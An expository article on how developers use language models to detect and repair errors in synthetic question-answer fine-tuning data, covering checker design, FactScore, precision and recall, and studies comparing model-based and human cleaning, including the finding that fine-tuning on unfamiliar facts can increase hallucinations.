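# Using language models to clean generated question-answer training data, and when it fails

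## How a language model cleans generated question-answer data

Fine-tuning adapts a general language model to a particular job. The model has already been trained on a large body of text, and a developer continues its training on a much smaller set of examples, which shifts its weights towards producing similar output. For a question-answering system, each example is a question paired with a good answer. Having people write these pairs is slow and expensive, and in many fields nobody has written enough of them, so developers often have a language model write the answers, and frequently the questions as well. The model that writes this synthetic question-answer data is the generator, and the model fine-tuned on it is the trained model. The process is called self-training when both are the same model, and distillation when a stronger model writes answers for a weaker one to imitate.

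Generating question-answer data with a language model is cheap. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, produced millions of pairs from Wikipedia text. Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 2,676 simulated conversations between students and a study-abroad adviser. But language models also write fluent statements that are false or that their source document does not support. Researchers call these hallucinations, and a model fine-tuned on the data can learn them. Paying people to check the data uses up the savings. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FactScore*, paid freelancers about $4 per machine-written biography to check its claims. In automated cleaning, a language model acts as the checker and looks for faulty items, and the developer's software discards or rewrites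 those it finds.

### How many errors generated text contains

In the Stanford dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) sampled 10,000 documents from each of several sources and had a language model check them for factual errors. The model found errors in 1.81% of real documents, 15.09% of synthetic documents generated at the smaller of two data scales, and 8.65% of those generated at the larger scale. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), which first published these figures, attributes the drop to the larger amount of real text used to train the generator.

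These rates are only a rough guide to errors in question-answer data. No person confirmed the judge's verdicts. The items were whole documents meant for a model's initial training, and a long document is more likely to contain an error than a two-sentence answer. The generator was also trained without help from an instruction-tuned model, so it was weaker than the models developers usually use to write answers. However, the judge classed about a third of the documents as text for which factuality is undefined, so the error rate among documents that do make factual claims would be roughly 1.5 times as high.

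Hosen audited actual training answers, but far fewer of them. Of 40 randomly chosen answers from the adviser conversations, 11 (27.5%) contained a clearly false or fabricated claim, and 16 (40%) did by a looser count. The sample is small, so the 95% intervals are wide (16% to 43% for the strict count and 26% to 55% for the loose one), and a single language model again judged the answers. The answers came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early model, and the question templates combined universities and degrees at random, so some questions were about programmes that do not exist. The same dataset had passed every format check. The scripts confirmed that all records had the right structure and that none was empty or duplicated, but they did not compare claims with a source.

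*X-Coder* (2026) reports a lower error rate for synthetic programming tasks. Human reviewers checked 150 tasks and found that 12.7% of the reference solutions were wrong even after automated verification.

### One pair, from passage to training

*Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) compares human and automated cleaning of answers about a Samsung television manual. It includes the prompts for each stage, which contain a worked question-answer pair showing the process from start to finish.

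The example starts with a passage about saving energy from a television manual. According to the passage, a feature called Motion Lighting adjusts the screen's brightness in response to movement in the picture, and the user can find it under Settings > General > Eco Solution. A person or the generator writes a question, in this case "Can I select Motion Lighting?" The generator then receives the question and the passage, with an instruction to answer briefly and conversationally. It answers that yes, the user can adjust Motion Lighting to reduce the television's power consumption.

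A second prompt gives the checker the question, passage and answer. The checker assigns the answer one of six labels: good, partial answer, answer not available in the manual, disfluent, hallucination, or some other error. It adds a short explanation for any label except "good". In this example, the answer is partial because it leaves out how to find the setting. A third prompt contains that explanation and a request for the smallest rewrite that fixes the fault. The rewrite keeps the original sentence and adds the menu path at the end. Answers labeled "good" skip this stage. In fine-tuning, the trained model receives the passage and question as input and learns to produce the final answer.

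The first answer contained nothing false. The checker in this design also looks for omissions and clumsy English, so the number of answers it changes is not a count of hallucinations.

### The choices that define a cleaning method

Once a checker has found a faulty item, the simplest response is to discard it, which is called filtering. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) applies a strict filter to mathematics, science and programming problems. A model writes up to eight solutions to a question, then checks each one in stages for consistency with the question, factuality and correctness. Each stage repeats the judgement up to five times, and a single negative judgement removes the solution. When the model had written only a few solutions per question, the strictest filter could leave too little data to train on. Filtering can also remove single claims from an answer. In *The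 Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), software splits a long answer into claims, drops those that fail the check and has a language model join the rest. If no claim survives, a refusal replaces the answer.

Repair keeps the item and rewrites the faulty part, so the dataset still covers the same questions. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, sort hallucinations into six types, only some of which a small rewrite can fix. Replacing a phrase can correct a wrong name or date, or a wrong relation between two things. An editor has to remove a sentence that describes an invented event, states an opinion as fact or makes a claim that no source can settle. Wrong names, dates and similar details made up 48.3% of the errors that their annotators found in 600 responses from three models, so small edits would fix about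 half. Unlike filtering, repair can also introduce new errors.

Developers must also choose which model does the checking. In self-cleaning, the generator checks its own work, as in Lee and Liang's method. Same-family cleaning uses another model from the same developer's series, usually a larger one. Lewis and colleagues, for example, had Llama-3-70B clean answers written by Llama-3-8B. They also tried an outside proprietary model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Self-cleaning costs the least and keeps private data in-house, but Lee and Liang warn that a model may write a wrong solution, accept it as valid and then train on it. They consider a checker useful even if it makes mistakes, provided that the items it accepts are better training data than the unfiltered ones.

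Self-training, which is easy to confuse with self-cleaning, means training a model on its own answers, even if a person or another model checked them. In the television-manual experiment, for example, one Llama-3 model learned from pairs that Llama-3 had written and GPT-4o had cleaned, which is self-training with an outside checker.

The checker also needs something to check against. For a grounded answer, one that must rest on a supplied document, the checker can read the document and decide whether it supports the answer. This is a narrower task than deciding whether the answer is true. A closed-book answer comes from the generator's memory, and a checker without documents can compare it only with its own memory. Mishra and colleagues use a system that first retrieves relevant texts and then looks for errors. Even with documents, a correct statement may be missing from the page used to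 check it. In an example from Min and colleagues, human annotators marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported because Arbore's own Wikipedia page does not mention it, although the newspaper's page does.

Most checkers give their verdict in words, in reply to a prompt. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* describes a way to read the verdict from the model's hidden states instead, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. The researchers feed a claim into the model, take the hidden state at the last token from a middle layer, and pass it to a probe, a simple logistic-regression classifier that predicts whether the claim has support. They train the probe on claims labelled by MiniCheck, a small model that estimates the probability that a document supports a claim. For biographies, the labelled claims were about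 250 people outside the training and test sets. The method needs documents only to train the probe. It also needs access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used with proprietary models that are available only through a web service.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a checker finds errors. Precision is the share of the items it marks as faulty that really are faulty. Recall is the share of all faulty items that it marks.

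For example, a set of 1,000 answers might contain 150 wrong ones. A checker marks 200 answers as wrong, of which 120 are wrong and 80 are false alarms. Its precision is 120/200, or 60%, and its recall is 120/150, or 80%. If the developer discards everything marked, 800 answers remain and 30 of them are wrong. The error rate falls from 15% to just under 4%, but the developer also loses 80 correct answers. If the developer instead sends the marked answers to a model for repair, that model is told to fix 80 answers that are already correct.

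Judging a checker takes both numbers, because one that marks every item reaches 100% recall. A single overall figure can also hide differences between kinds of error, so Mishra and colleagues compute both numbers separately for each of their six error types.

### FactScore

Precision and recall measure how well the checker performs, whereas FactScore, a metric that Min and colleagues introduced, is used to evaluate individual answers and, over many answers, the model that wrote them. First, a language model splits an answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information. Then a person or a model decides whether a chosen reference text supports each statement. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, calls these steps atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation.

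The energy-saving passage in the television manual also describes Auto Power Off, which turns the set off after four hours without use. Suppose a model answers a question about the two features like this: "Motion Lighting adjusts the brightness to on-screen movement and is in the Eco Solution menu. Auto Power Off turns the TV off after two hours without use." The claims are:

1. Motion Lighting adjusts the brightness to on-screen movement. (supported)
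2. Motion Lighting is in the Eco Solution menu. (supported)
3. Auto Power Off turns the TV off when nobody uses it. (supported)
4. Auto Power Off acts after two hours. (not supported)

The score is the fraction of claims that are supported, here 3/4 or 0.75. Grading the answer as a whole would have marked it wrong, and grading it by sentence would have given 0.5. Min and colleagues graded individual claims because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in their sample mixed supported and unsupported information. A model's FactScore is its average score over the prompts it answered.

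The calculation assumes that nobody could dispute whether the reference supports a claim, that the reference does not contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally. The last assumption is a simplification, since in the example a wrong waiting time counts as much as a menu's location. The score also ignores what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise it by saying less. Ending an answer early is especially likely to help, because Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* uses a similar measure and matches the number of claims across its training sets to keep length from distorting the comparison.

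Lewis and colleagues also found that the original procedure handles numbered lists badly, because it splits an answer into sentences before extracting claims. It extracted 19 claims from a five-step list on getting remote support. Seven were marked false, including the claims that the contact centre's number is 1 and that the PIN is 5, where both digits were list numbers. When they skipped the sentence-splitting, the same answer yielded eight sensible claims, and none were marked false. This matters when comparing models, because GPT-4o and the model trained on its answers used numbered lists most.

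FactScore's other fault is that it can mark down correct replies that amount to "I don't know". One model correctly replied that the manual section did not mention turning the television on by voice and covered only the power button. FactScore split this reply into two claims and scored it 0.5. The researchers therefore did not use FactScore on a second test set, in which most questions had no answer in the manual, and relied on human ratings instead.

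### An accurate dataset and an accurate model

Cleaning can reduce the errors in a dataset without reducing the errors that a model trained on it makes on new questions. Users of the model will notice its accuracy on new questions, which is called downstream factuality. A study that reports only how many faulty items a checker caught has not measured downstream factuality.

Before developers could ask a model to judge a question-answer pair in words, they checked pairs by comparing answers. Alberti and colleagues used three models in sequence. Given a passage saying that Boston took part in the first modern World Series in 1903, the first model picked out "1903" as a possible answer. The second wrote a question for that answer, asking when the Red Sox first went to the World Series. The third answered the question given only the passage. If its answer was also "1903", the pair stayed in the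 dataset.

The researchers inspected 90 items by hand and found that 39% of those the filter had kept were correct, against 16% of those it had discarded. Most of the kept data was still wrong. Even so, a model trained on about three million such examples and then fine-tuned on human-written ones answered 80.1% of the questions in the SQuAD2 reading benchmark exactly, up from 78.7% without the generated examples. Filtered data also worked better than unfiltered data. Fine-tuning on human-written examples may have corrected some of the damage, so the result does not show that errors are harmless.

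The filter also discarded many correct pairs. It kept 2.4 million of 8 million SQuAD2-style pairs. If the small hand-checked sample is representative, about 0.9 million of the pairs it kept were correct, and it discarded nearly as many correct ones. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) responds to the same loss by generating two questions for every candidate answer and testing each question separately.

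After fine-tuning on the unchecked adviser conversations, Hosen's model wrote answers closer in wording and meaning to the synthetic ones. But in a blind comparison on 50 test prompts, a language model rated the original model's answer higher on 46% and the fine-tuned model's higher on 18%. A check against official sources found four confident errors from the fine-tuned model on prompts where the original made none, and the training data already contained errors of the same kind. For example, international students in Australia generally do not qualify for Medicare, the public health scheme, but one training answer stated that they may after 12 months, and the fine-tuned model gave the period as six months. The training data probably caused the model's errors, but Hosen did not test this by fine-tuning a second model on corrected data.

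More surprisingly, a model can get worse even when its training data is correct. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on plot summaries from Wikipedia, which they treated as wholly correct. When the model then summarised other books and films, the share of its claims that were supported fell from 47.4% to 25.8%. Of the study's other two models, fine-tuned on the same data, one improved and one declined.

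A common explanation is familiarity, meaning how well a training item matches what the model already knows or would itself say. If an item states a fact that the model never absorbed, fine-tuning may teach it to assert things without any knowledge behind them. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

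perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities ).

A perplexity of 13 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. When Lewis and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to measure the perplexity of the questions in their datasets, the average was 13.0 for questions written by Llama-3, 13.4 for those by GPT-4o and 15.3 for those by people. Low perplexity is no evidence of truth, because a model also gives low perplexity to errors it would readily make itself.

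## The view that a stronger model can replace a human reviewer

If a model tends to accept the errors it would make itself, a developer can have a more capable model check the answers instead. On the most optimistic view, the stronger model can read each generated answer and correct the faulty ones as well as a human reviewer would, and the resulting dataset trains a model just as well as a human-reviewed one. The developer would save nearly all the cost of human review, and could use the same prompt to check five hundred answers or half a million.

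### Why a model might do as well as a person

The view is most plausible for grounded answers, because the checker only has to compare them with a page or so of text. A model that is too expensive to use for answering every customer may still be affordable as a checker, because it reads the training data only once.

People also make many mistakes. *Q-NL Verifier* (Schwabe, Siebel and colleagues, 2025) examined a benchmark of 24,000 questions that crowdworkers had written to express formal database queries in plain English. The researchers read 300 of them closely and found that only 60% had the same meaning as the query. When GPT-4o put the same 300 queries into English, 97% of its questions were correct. The crowdworkers were writing rather than reviewing, and people, the researchers themselves, judged both sets of questions. But a developer who pays for quick, cheap human work may get work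 closer in quality to the crowdworkers' than to the researchers'.

The most direct evidence comes from the television-manual study by Lewis and colleagues. *Self-Training for the Win!* (2025), a short Ohio State University notice about the study, makes the strong claim that, with automatic cleaning, self-training can match distillation in getting an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to outperform GPT-4o on practical tasks.

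### Four training sets from the same answers

In a forerunner to the television-manual experiment, *Mitigating Harms of LLMs via Knowledge Distillation for a Virtual Museum Tour Guide* (2023), Lewis and White used ChatGPT as the teacher of a much smaller model, T5-large, and reported that the smaller model hallucinated less. They studied distillation, while the television-manual experiment kept the questions and the generator fixed and varied the cleaning.

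Lewis and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer the 534 training questions, which crowdworkers had written for an earlier dataset, using the relevant sections of the manual. They made four training sets from its answers. They left the first unchanged, Lewis, the first author, read and corrected the second by hand, a Llama-3 model cleaned the third, and GPT-4o cleaned the fourth. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each set separately. For comparison, they also tested Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning, giving it a few worked examples in its prompt.

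People did a good deal of work before the automated cleaning began. The manual was a PDF that standard tools converted badly, so GPT-4o transcribed it section by section while Lewis checked and corrected its output. Many of the crowdworkers' questions were linked to the wrong section, and someone had to correct these links by hand too. The researchers then replaced the short extracts in the original dataset with whole sections. After these steps, the checker had clean text that a person had matched to the question. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can replace a person in reviewing the answers, but not in preparing the documents.

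GPT-4o first labelled the answers and then rewrote the faulty ones. Both prompts included the Motion Lighting question as a worked example. The labelling prompt had one other example, an answer about the television's programme guide that was correctly labelled "good". Neither example showed a hallucination, although hallucination was one of the six labels, so GPT-4o had only a one-line definition to go by. The rewriting prompt had no other examples, and its rewrite of the Motion Lighting answer added information without removing any.

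These prompts also conflict with the instruction to Llama-3 to keep its answers short. The Motion Lighting answer counts as faulty because it omits a menu path that the question did not strictly ask for. A checker that follows this example will tend to lengthen answers that were already true.

### The scores

The researchers measured downstream factuality with FactScore on 50 test questions about the manual. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same developer as GPT-4o, judged whether the manual supported each claim.

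| Training answers | FactScore |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.9077 |
| Cleaned by GPT-4o | 0.8966 |
| Corrected by the first author | 0.8810 |
| Not cleaned | 0.8798 |
| Cleaned by Llama-3 | 0.8202 |

The model trained on GPT-4o's corrections scored slightly higher than the one trained on a person's. Cleaning by Llama-3, however, increased the share of unsupported claims, from about 12% for the model trained on uncleaned answers to 18% for the model trained on cleaned ones.

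With only 50 questions, gaps of a point or two could easily arise by chance. The same paper's comparison of two other fine-tuned models gives a rough idea of how large chance differences are. Those models answered all 534 crowdsourced questions, and their scores differed by 0.0277, or 3.29 standard errors, so one standard error was about 0.0084. With 50 questions, the standard error would be larger by a factor of √(534/50), or about 3.3, which makes it about 0.028. By the usual rule of two standard errors, two scores must differ by roughly 0.055 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

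The GPT-4o-cleaned model scored 0.0156 above the manually cleaned one and 0.0168 above the uncleaned one, both far below that threshold. The Llama-cleaned model scored 0.0596 below the uncleaned one, just over the threshold, and 0.0764 below the GPT-4o-cleaned one, more clearly over it. So there is better evidence that cleaning with Llama hurt the model than that cleaning with GPT-4o helped.

This is only an estimate, because it assumes that scores vary as much between questions in one comparison as in the other and ignores variation between repeated training runs. Five models also allow ten pairwise comparisons, so one gap just over the threshold is weak evidence. Lewis and colleagues report that no model in this comparison was significantly better than untuned Llama-3. That finding covers only improvements, so it does not show whether the Llama cleaner did real damage.

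### What it means to match a person

GPT-4o and the human reviewer had similar scores, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4o can replace the reviewer, because a checker in this experiment could match the reviewer without improving the trained model at all. The model trained on manually corrected answers scored only 0.0012 higher than the model trained on uncorrected ones. Lewis and colleagues write that both kinds of cleaning outperformed no cleaning, which is true of the raw figures, but the difference for manual cleaning is practically zero.

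A better test would use a dataset on which human cleaning clearly helps and measure how much of that gain a model can reproduce. Lewis and colleagues suggest that their training set was too small for the choice of cleaner to matter much. If a tenth of the 534 answers had been faulty, for example, perfect cleaning would have changed only about 53. They also point out that the data contained too few examples of the model declining to answer, which correcting the existing answers would not fix.

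There was also little room for improvement. Untuned Llama-3 already scored 0.9077 when given the manual section, and every fine-tuned version scored lower. A developer who cared only about this measure would have kept the untuned model and skipped both cleaning and training. Fine-tuning can have other benefits, such as a consistent style or shorter prompts, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that fine-tuning on cleaned data of this kind makes answers more accurate.

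The comparison includes only one human reviewer, Lewis, the first author. Lewis knew what the study was for and had already worked closely through the manual, so these corrections were probably more careful than a typical paid reviewer's. But a single reader can miss errors that a second would catch. Another person might have produced a better or worse training set, and the scores can't be used to estimate how much human reviewers differ.

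### What the human raters found

Besides using FactScore, Lewis and colleagues had three linguistics PhD students rate the answers to the 50 test questions and to 50 harder questions from customers on community forums, many of which the manual does not answer. An answer counted as good if it had no errors, or if it correctly told the user that the manual section did not contain the information. The table includes results for GPT-4o answering the questions itself.

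| Model | Good answers, manual questions (of 50) | Good answers, forum questions (of 50) | Total (of 100) | Hallucinations (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 | 41 | 88 | 9 |
| Llama-3, no fine-tuning | 42 | 33 | 75 | 13 |
| Llama-3, GPT-4o-cleaned data | 40 | 30 | 70 | 13 |
| Llama-3, manually cleaned data | 40 | 29 | 69 | 14 |

On the manual questions, the two cleaned models gave the same number of good answers and four hallucinations each. Human ratings of the same questions therefore do not show the GPT-4o-cleaned model's small FactScore advantage. Both models gave fewer good answers than untuned Llama-3, but a difference of five or six in 100 could also easily be due to chance.

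The ratings involved some judgement. All three raters chose the same label for 63.14% of answers, and two of the three agreed on another 36.43%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.625. The majority decided the label, and in the few cases where all three disagreed, the researchers used the most serious one. The researchers told the raters to mark even minor faults, so the count of good answers is probably too low.

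The models also differed in the kinds of errors they made. On the forum questions, raters put nine answers from the GPT-4o-cleaned model in the "other" category, against five each for the manually cleaned model and untuned Llama-3. The paper's example of an "other" error is a reply to a customer who asked whether the television supports the HDR 10 picture format. The reply began with "No" and then explained that the document did not mention HDR 10. The explanation was accurate, but a customer would take the first word to mean that the television lacks the feature. Two answers from the manually cleaned model failed to address the question, compared with none from the GPT-4o-cleaned model. These counts are too small to rank the cleaners, but they suggest that models with similar error totals can make different errors.

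The GPT-4o-cleaned model also wrote longer answers than the manually cleaned one, by 16% on average across all 150 test questions. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o tends to include as much of the passage as possible when cleaning, even where the question does not call for it. On the manual questions, the GPT-4o-cleaned model's answers were indeed about 8% longer than untuned Llama-3's. But on the forum questions they were about as long as the untuned model's, while the manually cleaned model's were 18% shorter, so some of the gap may reflect a human editor's preference for brief answers.

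Extra length can raise a FactScore without making an answer more accurate. Suppose an answer contains three supported claims and one false one, for a score of 0.75. If the model adds two true statements from the passage, the score rises to 5/6, or 0.83, but the false claim is still there. This could explain part of the slight FactScore lead of the model trained on GPT-4o-cleaned data. It would also fit with the raters finding as many hallucinations in that model's answers as in those of the model trained on manually cleaned data.

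### How strong the checker must be

The human raters did not judge the models trained on uncleaned or Llama-cleaned data, so the most striking result, that Llama's cleaning did harm, depends entirely on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. A judge from the same developer as one of the cleaners might favour answers that resemble that cleaner's writing. Any such bias was not strong enough to decide the ranking, because untuned Llama-3, which had not been trained on GPT-4o's corrections, scored highest. The judge also compared claims with a passage, which leaves less room for a preference in style than an overall rating would. Even so, a second judge or human ratings of the model trained on Llama-cleaned data would have made the finding much firmer.

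The size of the Llama cleaner is also uncertain, because the paper's text and results table describe it differently. If it was Llama-3-70B, the cleaner was from the same family as the generator and had almost nine times as many parameters. If it was Llama-3-8B, the model made its own data worse, and the experiment doesn't test stronger models from the same family.

The view that a stronger model can replace a human reviewer is harder to defend if Llama-3-70B did the cleaning. It is generally more capable than Llama-3-8B, which generated the data, so being stronger than the generator would not have been enough. Llama-3-70B may have shared too many of the smaller model's mistakes, or it may have been worse than GPT-4o at following the cleaning instructions. The trained models' scores cannot be used to tell whether the cleaner missed errors, flagged correct material or rewrote material badly,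 since any of these could lower the quality of the data.

GPT-4o also made the kind of mistake it was supposed to remove. When it answered the test questions itself, raters found nine hallucinations in 100 answers, compared with 13 for untuned Llama-3. Its error rate as a checker could be lower, since checking may be easier than answering, but its answers alone give no reason to treat its verdicts as correct.

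Of the two models Lewis and colleagues tried as cleaners, only GPT-4o produced data on which the trained model did about as well as with manual cleaning. For the cleaning step, this is evidence against their statement, made when discussing reproducibility, that their findings "do not hinge on the unique capabilities of GPT". A developer who chose an open model to keep private documents in-house could not assume it would work as well.

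The two cleaners, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, also date from April and May 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. A current open model might well avoid the damage that the Llama cleaner appears to have done, and a current proprietary model might find errors that GPT-4o missed. The experiment is more useful as a warning that two plausible checkers can have opposite effects than as a guide to which one to choose now. To choose between current cleaners, a developer can repeat the comparison on a small scale, provided that it includes a model trained on uncleaned data.

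The notice's claim about outperforming GPT-4o comes from a different test than the cleaning comparison. It matches the results for a Llama-3 model trained on 416 generated question-answer pairs and 100 added examples of declining to answer. Raters judged 91 of that model's 100 answers good, compared with 88 for GPT-4o, a difference too small to establish which model was better. GPT-4o had cleaned all the generated pairs, and the researchers did not train a version on the uncleaned pairs. The result therefore shows that a pipeline with automated cleaning can work well, but not how much the cleaning contributed.

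### Checking people's annotations in customer support

A larger test of model-based filtering comes from customer support at Airbnb, where a language model checks data that people produced, the reverse of the usual roles. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches about 10,000 documents and suggests replies to human support staff. The staff mark which reply they prefer, whether they used it, which documents were relevant and what information was missing. The company uses these annotations to retrain the models that search for documents, rank them and write the replies.

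A language model filters the data before training, removing examples whose annotations conflict with what the employee told the customer. For example, an employee might advise a customer on the basis of a cancellation policy but mark the policy as irrelevant. The filter also removes examples that follow the prompt poorly. To measure its effect, the researchers trained the models with and without filtering on the same batches of annotations. The filter removed 14.3% of the examples for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies.

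Filtering raised the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top 75 search results from 67.0% to 70.8%. The overlap between the documents that the system cited and those that people cited rose from 0.112 to 0.131. The other three measures, including the helpfulness of the replies, did not change significantly. Response correctness, which covers factual accuracy and compliance with company policy, was the closest measure of whether the final replies were factual. It was 0.880 both with and without the filter, even though the filter had removed a third of the examples used to train the reply-writing model.

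Even the search result is uncertain. Three of the five figures for training without the filter (0.670 for the search measure, 0.394 for ranking precision and 0.112 for citations) are identical to those that Zhao and colleagues report elsewhere for models trained on an older set of annotations. This may be a coincidence, but if the figures come from the older models, the comparison mixes the effect of the filter with the effect of better annotations. Zhao and colleagues also report in the appendix that the search model did best when trained on a mixture of annotations that reviewers agreed with and ones they disputed, which is hard to reconcile with a large benefit from removing inconsistent examples.

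In the same study, the language model and human reviewers both checked whether the annotations fitted what the staff had told customers. The researchers report a correlation above 0.90 between the model's and the humans' scores, so they average them into one measure that is cheaper to use at scale.

However, the table they cite for this contains only eight pairs of averages, one for each combination of four annotation tasks and two working methods. The correlation between those averages is indeed about 0.90, but this only shows that the model and the humans found roughly the same tasks hard, which is much weaker than agreeing on which individual annotations were wrong. The averages themselves sometimes differed too. When staff recorded missing information after a conversation had ended, human reviewers accepted 70.3% of their annotations and the model accepted 57.6%. If the humans were right,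 a filter based on the model's verdicts would have discarded many sound annotations.

Zhao and colleagues do not fully replace human reviewers with a model. They use the model to check annotations about missing information but not to create them, because creating them requires knowledge of how the support operation works.

### A small checker for database questions

In their study of database queries, Schwabe and colleagues measure both the accuracy of the cleaned data and the performance of a model trained on it. They work with knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, such as a person and a prize. Users must query these databases in a formal language, so the goal is to train a model that turns ordinary questions into queries. To generate the training data, GPT-4o does the reverse, writing the question that a given query expresses.

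Typical errors are easy to miss because the question still sounds natural. One query asked for a body of water that has the Los Angeles River as a tributary. GPT-4o kept the right names but reversed the relation, asking which body of water is a tributary of the Los Angeles River.

The checker here is a classifier built on ModernBERT, a text-analysis model much smaller than GPT-4o. The researchers had GPT-4o write two questions for each query, a correct one and one that looked very similar to it but meant something different, and trained the classifier to tell them apart. The version that worked best for filtering takes the query and question together as input and scores the pair from 0 to 1. The researchers kept pairs that scored at least 0.6 and judged the accuracy of the questions in those pairs by hand, using the same 300 queries as before.

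| Who wrote the questions | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 61% | 91% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88% | 93% | 91% |
| o1-mini | 94% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 93% |
| Crowdworkers | 60% | 81% | 43% |

For Llama 3's questions, the filter cut the error rate from 39% to 9%. This supports part of the case for automated review, since no person had to read the questions to decide which to keep. It also suggests that a checker needs skill at the particular task more than general ability. A small model trained on thousands of deliberately misleading examples was enough, although a stronger model had to write those examples first.

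The filter was much less useful on good data. GPT-4o's 300 questions contained about nine errors, and roughly six remained after filtering. The classifier discarded about 21 questions to remove the other three or so errors, so most of the discarded questions must have been correct. Some false positives occurred because the generator was given descriptions of the things named in a query and sometimes used those words in place of the names. The classifier was given only the names, so it could flag a valid paraphrase as an error.

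To measure the effect on a trained model, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini twice, each time on 500 of GPT-4o's question-query pairs. One set was unfiltered, and the other contained only pairs that the classifier scored above 0.5. GPT-4o-mini translated 43% of questions into correct queries without fine-tuning, 88% after training on the unfiltered pairs, and 89% after training on the filtered pairs. Nearly all the improvement came from training on generated data, rather than from filtering it. A larger benefit from filtering was unlikely because GPT-4o's questions were already 97% correct. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with Llama 3's questions, where the filter had removed far more errors.

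## The view that a model's own judgement is the better filter

According to a second view, a training answer should match what the model already knows as well as being correct, and the match can matter more. Fine-tuning on a true statement that is new to the model may do more damage than fine-tuning on a false one the model would have produced anyway. Developers who accept this would filter the data by the judgement of the model they are about to train, rather than have a strong checker or a careful person keep the correct answers, and would tolerate some errors in what remains.

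### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short closed-book questions such as "Where is Paris located?" All the training answers were correct, so errors in the data could not explain any harm from the training.

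They first measured what the model knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen solved examples, and collected 17 answers per prompt. One was the greedy answer, for which the model takes the most probable token at every step, and the other 16 involved some randomness. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

- HighlyKnown: the greedy answer was always correct (24% of questions).
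- MaybeKnown: the greedy answer was sometimes correct (23%).
- WeaklyKnown: the greedy answer was never correct, but at least one of the random ones was (17%).
- Unknown: no answer was ever correct (36%).

Next they built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known answers and few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, the Unknown questions made almost no difference. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised everything, they were clearly harmful. The researchers fitted a simple equation to the results, with accuracy in per cent:

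accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known answers learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown answers learned ÷ all examples)

The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. For a training set that is half Unknown, the last term predicts a loss of about 4 points once the model has learned everything, and the measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The model also forgot facts it had known. After 50 passes through a set of only Unknown questions, it answered 55.8% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, compared with 95.6% at the best stopping point.

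However, the model was more accurate when trained only on MaybeKnown questions (43.6%) than when trained only on HighlyKnown questions (40.5%), the most familiar kind. This was mainly because it improved on facts that it had previously recalled only some of the time. A filter that kept only the answers a model was surest of would therefore discard some of the most useful ones.

The researchers also tried replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8% and no longer fell with further training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of the full set right, compared with 43% before.

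These results came from one model and very short answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still presents them as part of the current explanation of the problem, along with a related finding that models fine-tuned on widely known facts tend to be more accurate than those fine-tuned on obscure ones. Later experiments have repeated the effect in other models and clarified when it occurs.

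Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented people to control exactly what a model knew. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. The researchers first taught a small Qwen2.5 model about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about both known and unknown people. When every training question about one attribute, such as degree subject, concerned unknown people, the model's accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. If some questions about known people remained, the damage grew slowly until questions about unknown people dominated.

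After learning unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name when it produced an answer. A small amount of known material near the end of training restored much of that weight and the lost accuracy. This suggests that developers may not need to remove every unfamiliar example if they keep some familiar examples of every kind of question.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment on three open models and found the same pattern. They trained the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts reached 93% and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

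Kaplan and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on unknown facts does harm mainly by teaching a model to guess. If so, all unknown facts should do similar harm. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely, but a million name-like places reduced its accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while a million random identifiers reduced it by at most 4.

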